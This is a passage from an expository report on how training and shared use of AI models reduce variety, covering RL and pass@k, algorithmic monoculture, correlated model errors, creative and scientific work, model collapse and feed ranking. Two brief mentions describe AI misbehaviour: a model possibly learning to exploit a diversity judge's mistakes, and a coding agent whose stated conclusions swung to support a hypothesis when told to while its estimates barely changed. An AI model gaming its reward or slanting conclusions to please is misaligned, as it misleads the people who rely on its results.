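On a single problem, however, a higher p always raises pass@k unless pass@k is already 1. Making the answers more alike therefore doesn't lower pass@k on that problem if it also makes them more often correct. When pass@k falls across a whole test, p must have fallen on some problems, even if it rose on others.

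This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. A change that makes it more reliable on familiar problems may suppress an approach it needs for a rare one. Suppose its chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt (pass@1) falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Its chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) then falls from 92 to 23 per cent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points on another problem would hide this loss in the average pass@1.

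Noisy sampling also reduces variety, because training programs often sample only eight answers per problem. If p, the chance of a correct answer, is 1 per cent, all eight will be wrong 92 per cent of the time, so there is rarely a correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates for other problems keep changing the same parameters.

Variety can also be valuable in itself. Ten copies of one acceptable bakery name would get full marks on pass@k, but many customers of the same model might end up with that name. Graded rewards create a similar conflict within a single problem. A model that always scores 0.5 has a higher average than one that scores 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, but the best of eight answers averages 0.5 for the first model and almost 0.9 for the second.

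### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Researchers first noticed the loss of variety in models trained on human feedback, a method that bases the reward on people's judgements of answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, lists a narrow range of outputs among the limitations of these models. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that such training improves answers but makes them less varied.

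Training a model to imitate examples can also reduce variety. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models taught board games from examples of good moves often lost more variety than their gain in accuracy required. Giving them several optimal moves for each position reduced the loss. *PRISM* (2026) cites analyses that trace much of the loss of variety to the data developers use after initial training, so the form of the reward cannot fully explain it.

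The argument became sharper in 2025, when developers were training models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training and concluded that the starting models already contained all of the trained models' lines of reasoning. Given many attempts, the starting model could solve some problems that the trained model could not.

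Two other teams have published figures that show the same pattern. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a model on programming problems, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained one on mathematics. Both teams used GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question.

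| Test | k | pass@1 before and after (%) | pass@k before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 128 | 21.1, 25.7 | 54.1, 51.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 128 | 21.1, 26.8 | 51.0, 49.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 256 | 64.5, 77.5 | 96.2, 93.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 256 | 7.4, 10.8 | 53.3, 46.7 |

Some of the falls are small in absolute terms, at about seven of 276 problems on CodeContests and two of 30 on AIME, but scores fell on all four tests. With a simpler training method, Chen and colleagues measured larger losses on two harder sets of problems, where pass@256 fell from 78.5 to 68.7 per cent and from 80.9 to 72.4 per cent.

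The gains in pass@1 may also overstate the improvement in reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that the starting model scored higher when they accepted a correct answer in any of a response's boxes. Some of its apparent errors were therefore in presentation, which even brief training can correct.

However, Orney and colleagues cite work that found reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities to new tasks, including a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on prolonged training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two outcomes apart. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls, training has mainly moved probability among solutions the model could already find. If the model solves problems it could not solve before with the same number of attempts, its abilities have grown.

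Chen and colleagues argue that both can happen in the same training run. They found that after training, the model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it failed every attempt at a larger number of problems that the starting model had solved, so the overall score fell. Some of the newly solved problems could be due to chance, which the team examines in an appendix. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so failing them all once does not show that it lacks the ability.

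The second experiment is more informative because it changed the training, and it showed that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce pass@k. Updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on two difficult tests. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop tended to grow with the success rate.

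It is less clear that the model acquired new abilities. When all eight answers are wrong, this method can only make those answers less likely, which pushes the model towards other answers. Some of these other answers may be solutions that the starting model would have found in 10,000 attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about how many times a model must fail before it counts as unable to solve a problem.

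### Overtraining

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to *overtraining*, which means training on a problem after further progress on it no longer raises the score of interest. Suppose one of eight sampled answers is correct. If the true chance p of a correct answer is also 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on this problem can still raise pass@1, but it cannot usefully raise pass@256 and may lower p on other problems.

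One success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of p, since a problem with a 1 per cent success rate produces at least one success about 8 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by assuming all values of p were equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, they calculated that the expected benefit to pass@256 is about 32 times as large for a problem with no successes as for a problem with one.

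In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 maths problems, without a KL penalty. The share of problems on which at least seven of the model's eight answers were correct rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent, so most of the later training went to problems the model had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the average share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) on two other problem sets barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

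Stopping early would have avoided much of this loss. In a related training run, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one of these tests from 73.7 to 77.4 per cent but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points. The team's method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those that the model often solves. It matched or exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on all four tests, but on three of them the gain was at most 0.4 points. The fourth gain, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME, amounts to three problems.

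This is good evidence that long training on mastered problems reduces variety in one 7-billion-parameter model trained on one set of problems. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, and they expect other causes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several candidates, including limits on the size of each training update, biases from the model's architecture, and random variation, which can accumulate over a long run and degrade the distribution the model is learning to match. More than one of these explanations may be correct.

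### Scoring sets of answers

*Set-level reinforcement learning* changes the score itself. In the recipe that Orney and colleagues propose, the training program

1. samples several answers to one question;
2. forms smaller sets from them, such as every possible pair;
3. scores each set and subtracts the average score of all the sets;
4. credits each answer with the average result of the sets that contain it.

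An ordinary reinforcement learning method then makes answers with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. The sets reuse the same answers, so the program does not have to sample a new group for every score.

The score can be anything that people want from a set. *Poly-EPO*, the version that Orney and colleagues tested, uses

set score = average reward × (number of different approaches ÷ number of answers in the set)

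Another language model sorts the answers by approach. Suppose the model solves a problem twice using algebra and once using geometry, and fails once using trial and error. The pair of algebra answers scores 1 × ½ = 0.5. A pair with one algebra answer and the geometry answer scores 1, and any pair that includes the wrong answer scores 0.5. The average over all six pairs is 0.67.

| Answer | Credit when scored separately | Credit when scored in pairs |
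|---|---|---|
| Algebra, correct | +0.25 | 0 |
| Algebra, correct | +0.25 | 0 |
| Geometry, correct | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Trial and error, wrong | −0.75 | −0.17 |

Scoring each answer separately rewards all three correct answers equally, whereas scoring them in pairs favours the rarer correct approach. An answer's credit then depends partly on the other answers in its set, much as a hen's cage average depended partly on the other hens. But each answer belongs to several sets, so some of the luck of the grouping averages out.

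The choice of score matters as much as the use of sets. If the pairs in this example were scored by pass@2, all six would get 1, because each contains a correct answer, and with equal scores no answer would receive any credit. Pass@k rewards a correct answer most when correct answers are rare. It never rewards a wrong answer, but *Poly-EPO* sometimes does. For example, if three correct answers use algebra, one wrong answer uses a new approach, and answers are scored in sets of three, the wrong answer gets a credit of +0.03 and each correct answer gets −0.01. Orney and colleagues intend this, because an approach that fails at first may succeed later.

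Other methods calculate an answer's contribution differently. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied a set of answers is with and without a given answer, and adds the difference to that answer's ordinary credit. This is a difference reward, like the one for drivers on a crowded road. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses no sets and divides each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer, so a rare answer gets a larger reward than an equally good common one. At the optimum, the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original reward.

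*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards with several parts, such as the separate tests a program must pass. The model writes three answers in a row, so it can take the earlier ones into account. The training program draws many random weightings of the parts, finds the best of the three answers under each weighting, and averages those best scores. Three copies of one answer score badly unless that answer is best under nearly every weighting.

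### What set-level training gained and what it cost

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and report that *Poly-EPO* raised pass@k by up to 20 per cent. With GRPO, the number of different successful approaches began to shrink after about 200 training steps, and the starting model did better than the trained one from as few as 32 attempts. Giving each answer its own bonus for being unusual, as rated by the same judge, kept the number of successful approaches roughly constant, but the starting model still overtook the trained one from as few as 32 attempts. On problems with unlimited correct solutions, *Poly-EPO* found more than five times as many successful approaches as GRPO.

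Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues provide the clearest example of collapse. In their maze task, a model writes out a route to an exit, collecting gold and diamonds and avoiding lava, but no route can meet all of these goals. MuSiQue is a reading test in which the model must combine facts from several paragraphs. The table gives the average score of the best answer out of 3 or 30. "Best-of-k training" rewards answers for raising the best score in a group, using the ordinary combined reward.

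| Model | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.341 | 0.714 | 0.310 | 0.423 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| Best-of-k training | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.832 |

After GRPO training, giving the model 27 extra attempts at a maze did not improve its results. Vector Policy Optimization did better, but with 30 attempts the untrained model still beat every trained one. On MuSiQue, the untrained model was so weak that its variety helped little, and all three kinds of training improved results greatly. Losing variety therefore does the most harm when the starting model already produces some excellent answers and a program can pick them out.

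In a separate comparison, GRPO with three times as many samples reached 0.763 for the best of three answers, against 0.779 for Vector Policy Optimization, so the latter's advantage on MuSiQue did not come simply from scoring more answers in training. Vector Policy Optimization depends on rewards whose parts favour different answers. On a set of chat questions where the parts nearly always agreed, its best answers were no better than those from ordinary training.

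Bagirov and colleagues trained a model directly to maximise the best score in a group of programs, where a program's score is the share of tests it passes. On five sets of problems, the best of 128 programs scored on average 0.8 to 9.1 points higher than before training, and up to 3.7 points higher than with the strongest competing method. The main drawback is that training needs many samples per problem.

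Some systems have no program that can pick out the best answer, so the model has to combine several attempts itself. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trained for this by scoring each set of attempts on the final answer the model wrote after reading them. A wrong attempt earns credit if it helps the model reach a correct final answer, and the method needs no separate measure of variety. With equal training compute, *SPIRAL* used repeated samples up to 11 times as efficiently as GRPO, and its performance was up to 15 per cent higher when the model combined its attempts. The two methods performed about equally on single attempts and when the most common answer was chosen.

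Training a model to produce good sets of answers can make its single answers worse. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, GRPO did better than Vector Policy Optimization with one attempt but worse with many. Chen and colleagues' method also had a lower pass@1 than GRPO on MATH-500, at 75.6 per cent against 77.5. If users will see only one answer, its expected reward is the right thing to maximise.

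Li and colleagues' results suggest that this sacrifice is not always necessary. Adding *SetPO* to GRPO raised average pass@1 on six mathematics tests from 47.2 to 52.8 per cent. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415. A plausible reason is that trying different approaches throughout training helps a model find better ones, which also improve its single answers.

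Methods that reward variety also need a way to measure it, and that measure is a new proxy. *SetPO* uses a separate model to compare the meanings of answers, and *Poly-EPO* relies on its judge. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes variety in wording from variety in approach. A measure that confuses the two would reward a model for rephrasing one solution. Orney and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore tone and phrasing, but acknowledge that a model could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

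## Many people and firms relying on the same few models

People and firms each pick the model that works best for their own decisions. If most of them pick the same one, they share its mistakes and tendencies. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that reliance on a shared algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. This harm can occur under ordinary conditions, without the sudden shock people usually associate with monoculture, such as a disease that kills every plant at once.

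### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm knows it.

1. Each firm chooses how to rank the applicants. It can use its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking.
2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
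3. The first firm hires the applicant at the top of its ranking.
4. The second firm hires the highest applicant on its ranking who is still available.

The group outcome is the total value of the two people hired.

Suppose there are three applicants, one good and two equally weak. A recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent, so it is the better tool for a firm acting alone. The table gives the chance of hiring the good applicant.

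| Choices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off than when they used recruiters. The first adoption raises the adopter's chance by 6.25 percentage points and lowers the other firm's by 3.25. The second raises the adopter's chance by 2 points and lowers the other firm's by 7.5. As in Manheim's model with a threshold, a trial with one adopter would correctly show a benefit to the group.

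The loss comes from cases where the first firm misses the good applicant. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm then hires the algorithm's second choice, who is the good applicant only half the time. A recruiter making a fresh ranking would find the good applicant 65 per cent of the time. The second firm would therefore be better off with its own recruiter, but the firms choose their method before they know which will hire first. A firm that uses the algorithm gains 10 points if it hires first and loses 6 points if it hires second.

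Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for recruiters of any given accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this result. Their proof needs two conditions besides the basic one that a more accurate ranking gives a better first choice on average:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list is worth more, on average, than the second choice on the same list.
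- The firm that hires second gets a better applicant, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in all. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. The theorem also concerns algorithms that are only somewhat better than recruiters. In the example above, if the algorithm ranked the good applicant last only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that one of the firms hires that person would rise to 90 per cent.

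The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are small. In one example with three applicants, the total value of the people hired is about 4 per cent lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose for themselves, the total value is at least half of the highest total that any combination of choices could achieve. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that no applicant has a negative value and every source is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. They call the result reassuring, but it still allows losses much larger than 4 per cent, and they show that in some cases the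 loss is close to half.

Two assumptions in the hiring model probably make monoculture look worse than it is. The first is that firms follow their rankings mechanically. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve drastically when firms use the algorithm's output strategically. The second is that recruiters' mistakes are independent. Real recruiters read the same CVs and often favour the same universities and employers, so replacing them with one algorithm may reduce variety less than it does in the model.

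### Five firms and the same rejected applicants

Monoculture can also change who bears the mistakes. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the firms switch to a shared tool that wrongly rejects only 5 per cent, each firm makes half as many mistakes, but they all reject the same people, so 5,000 in every 100,000 good applicants get no offer.

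No firm would find this problem in its own records. Even the average good applicant seems better off, with 4.75 offers instead of 4.5. The switch is an improvement if the group outcome is the number of correct decisions, but a serious loss if it is the number of good applicants who get at least one offer.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object to this kind of argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a firm that rejects one applicant still has a vacancy and will hire someone else. With three applicants, two vacancies and random rankings, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of missing out in either case. The five-firm example avoids this result only because it lets each firm accept everyone who passes its test, so separate tests create more jobs.

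The objection is right about jobs, but the example still applies where the number of places is not fixed. A bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard. If all banks use the same credit score, someone whose score is wrongly low may be unable to borrow anywhere, and the loan does not necessarily go to anyone else.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture makes employers more likely to exclude an entire social group, because that depends on the algorithms' biases. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. They take the loss of information more seriously, since several different rankings together contain more evidence about the applicants than one does. One remedy would be to combine the separate algorithms into one ensemble for everyone to use. This could match or beat the separate algorithms, although they are unsure whether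 it is practical.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models protects against shared mistakes only if the models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

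Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer may be much more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

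Later studies found similar patterns:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The 87 per cent figure is the better evidence of shared mistakes, since a vote can also lose to the best model simply because many of the voters are weak.
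- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who independently give an event a 30 per cent chance will miss by the same amount if it happens.

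Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to show how much correlation matters. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They are both wrong on 1 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, 3.3 per cent if ρ is 0.26, 4.2 per cent if ρ is 0.36, and 10 per cent if the models are identical. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces the shared errors from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, a bigger improvement than lowering ρ to 0.26.

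The two middle values of ρ come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Differences in accuracy mattered more, and the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs.

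Buying models from different suppliers is therefore weak protection against shared mistakes. Better models may reduce those mistakes even if their remaining errors are more alike. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a hiring simulation with 20 models, 60 real CVs and 30 job descriptions. When firms used the newest model from each of five companies, they hired better applicants than when they chose among all the models at random, although the newest models' ratings were more correlated. Firms got the worst results when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts.

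In a separate simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have had no interview. When the firms used language models, about 20 per cent had none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure how many suitable applicants the models excluded. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose among their offers, a shared model helped the successful applicants, who received offers from more firms and so were more likely to get a job they wanted.

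### Stories and metaphors

When people use AI for creative work, the group may lose variety, because people who separately ask the same model for ideas may receive similar ones. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated these writers' stories as more creative than stories written without the ideas, but the stories were also more alike. Here, each story is an individual, its rating is the proxy, and the variety across all the stories is part of the group outcome.

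More recent experiments have tested whether this trade-off depends on how people and AI divide the work. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through six stages, each handled by a different person or AI agent: planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative but less varied than those made entirely by people.

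The researchers then had people do one kind of task in chains otherwise run by AI. Human planning increased variety and kept the stories as creative as the all-AI ones. Human revision also increased variety but made the stories less creative. Human writing or reviewing increased variety much less. The results suggest that a person's early choices can survive several rounds of AI editing, but each condition had only 21 to 24 complete chains.

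Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and to explain each one briefly. One group worked without AI, a second received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and a third invented their own metaphors before GPT-4o suggested explanations. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the rest of its pool, so lower numbers mean more variety.

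| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI-generated metaphors made both pools less varied and almost removed the non-native speakers' advantage. But each writer had a reason to use them, because independent evaluators rated these writers 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for how apt their metaphors were and how well they explained them. Native speakers also scored nearly 5 points higher for novelty and surprise.

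Writers who invented their own metaphors kept most of the variety in the metaphors themselves. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, this pool was also more uniform than the one written without AI, so the loss of variety had shifted from the ideas to the wording.

The trade-off did not appear among non-native speakers who chose to work with the AI in their own language, had the result translated into English, and invented their own metaphors. They received higher ratings than non-native speakers without AI and also produced a more varied pool of metaphors. This result is promising but not firm, because it rests on about 40 people who chose the language themselves and may have differed from the other writers in ways that also affected their metaphors.

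Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with AI characters based on the writers' real backgrounds. They used three models, had some characters work in other languages, and increased the randomness of the models' word choices. In the main comparison, the most varied simulated pool had about 75 per cent of the variety of the pool written without AI. More randomness helped only up to a point, and beyond that one model began to produce gibberish.

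### Variety as more people adopt AI

These experiments compare groups in which everybody or nobody uses AI in a given way, whereas in practice people adopt it gradually. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define a pool's variety as the average difference between two works drawn from it at random. If a share x of people use AI, then

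variety = (1 − x)² × D(people) + x² × D(AI users) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

where the three Ds are the average differences between two works by people without AI, between two works by AI users, and between one work of each kind.

Suppose D(people) and D(between) are both 0.6 and D(AI users) is 0.3. Variety then equals 0.6 − 0.3x². When 10 per cent of people use AI, variety falls only from 0.6 to 0.597, because few random pairs consist of two AI users. At 50 per cent adoption it is 0.525, and at 100 per cent it is 0.3. If D(between) is instead 0.7, because AI-assisted works differ more from the others, the first users increase variety, but full adoption still reduces it to 0.3. A small pilot could therefore be misleading about the effect of widespread use.

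Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people working with AI in several ways, then mixed them in different proportions to simulate different levels of adoption. With a single model, quality generally rose as adoption increased, but variety fell, most steeply when users copied the AI's answer.

Two changes reduced the loss of variety. When AI supplied the ideas but people wrote the final text, hypotheses at full adoption were more varied than those written without AI, and stories were only slightly less varied. Using five models with many different personas, rather than one model without personas, also increased variety in most settings. This result is more encouraging than the small benefit Gorbett and colleagues found from mixing model families, but variety in stories is not the same as independence of errors, and the personas may explain part of the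 increase.

The two experiments support different conclusions about which part of the work people should keep. Dong and Yakura's results favour having people supply the ideas, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that more variety remained when people wrote the final text. This is probably because a metaphor is almost the whole of a one-line answer, so a writer who accepts the AI's idea has little to add, while someone who turns an idea into a story of several sentences has to make many more choices. In both experiments, the most variety remained when people supplied most of what the researchers compared.

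### Forty-one million scientific papers

The largest study of this kind is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained for the study identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers per year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. However, the range of topics studied was 4.63 per cent smaller in research that used AI.

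The team measured this range by converting each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers that used AI and of papers that did not, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for papers that used AI. A single unusual paper can affect this measure, but a second measure, of how evenly the papers spread over topics, also showed more concentration. The range was narrower for papers that used AI in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

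The comparison supports the claim that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but not the broader claim in the paper's summary that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and adding them to the rest cannot remove any topic. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI projects replace more varied work that scientists would otherwise have done.

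The study is observational, so the researchers recorded what scientists did without assigning anyone to use AI. This design can show that AI use, productivity and narrower topics go together across many fields and decades, which no laboratory experiment could do, but it cannot by itself show that AI caused the differences. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and someone who writes many papers has more chances to write one that uses AI. The advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

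A plausible explanation for the narrower range is that AI methods need a lot of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster in areas where data are plentiful, and that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost none of the pattern. Most of the period studied also came before modern language models, and the common methods included much older statistical techniques, so the results are weak evidence that today's chatbots give scientists the same ideas.

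If AI users avoid some topics because data is lacking, a tool that supplies the missing data should draw researchers to those topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. This study provides better evidence of cause and effect, because the structures arrived almost overnight and mattered most for the proteins that had none. It covers only one tool in one field, but it shows that AI does not always narrow research.

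### Twenty runs of the same coding agent

Scientists can now ask an AI agent to do an entire statistical analysis. If thousands use the same agent, they might all analyse their data in the same way. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this by asking whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. The researchers ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

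| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of statistical models | 15.9 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Found a significant negative effect | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| Found no significant effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Found a significant positive effect | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the variety of human methods and Claude Code exceeded it. This is good evidence against the simplest concern, that every run would settle on one standard analysis. But runs that each try more models can still resemble one another, and some results suggest uniformity. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of runs, and Claude Code rarely found the positive effects that human teams reported. The agents could also search the web, where they might have found published work on this well-known dataset.

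When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that concluded that it was supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the estimates barely changed. If many scientists gave similar instructions, their papers could agree with one another because of the instructions rather than the data.

### When AI learns from its own output

Each person's use of a shared model can indirectly affect everyone who uses the next one, because people publish what they make with AI and developers may train later models on it. This can lead to *model collapse*, the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. Unusual material disappears first.

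Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model this as a game in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. People work in pairs and equally share the benefit of what they produce. They can do the work themselves, use AI or do nothing, and they tend to copy those who do well. AI work is at first as good as human work and takes less effort, but its quality falls as more of the population uses AI.

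In one example, a person's own work takes 2 units of effort and produces a benefit of 4.5, or 2.25 for each partner. Without AI, everyone works and ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 units of effort, so the first person to try it gets 3, and the partner still gets 2.5.

As AI spreads, the benefit of AI work falls by twice the share of people using it. Once half the population uses AI, AI work produces a benefit of 3.5, which is 1 less than human work. An AI user bears half of this loss, which cancels the 0.5 they save in effort, so nobody has a reason to switch. Their partner bears the other half without saving any effort. The average result is now 2.25, lower than before AI existed.

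Baumann and colleagues proved that this kind of loss always occurs in their model if people would do the task without AI and quality falls steeply enough that some of them continue to work without it. If quality falls more gently, everyone uses AI, and the group gains only if the saving in effort exceeds the loss in quality. AI always helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do, if it is worth using at all. But people who get used to AI for such tasks may also start using it where it makes the group worse off.

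The conclusion depends heavily on how far quality actually falls. In the game, quality depends only on how many people use AI, and AI work is never better than human work. Developers can filter their training data, pay people for new material or keep an older model in service, and any of these would weaken the link between use and quality. The game therefore explains well how sensible individual choices could damage a shared tool, but it provides no evidence that they are doing so now.

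## Ranking systems that maximise each user's engagement

Users of a social media platform share the same supply of posts, but the platform usually chooses posts for each user separately. It tries to predict which ones that user will click on, reply to or keep watching. Platforms call this behaviour engagement. In this report's terms, each user's feed is an individual, engagement is the proxy, and the group outcome includes the quality of public debate and of the posts people write.

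### How a platform ranks a feed

The platform first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post, and the platform ranks the posts by

score = the sum of weight × predicted probability over all the actions

In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its ranking formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. According to a former Facebook data scientist quoted in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted half as much as a retweet (sharing the post), and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet.

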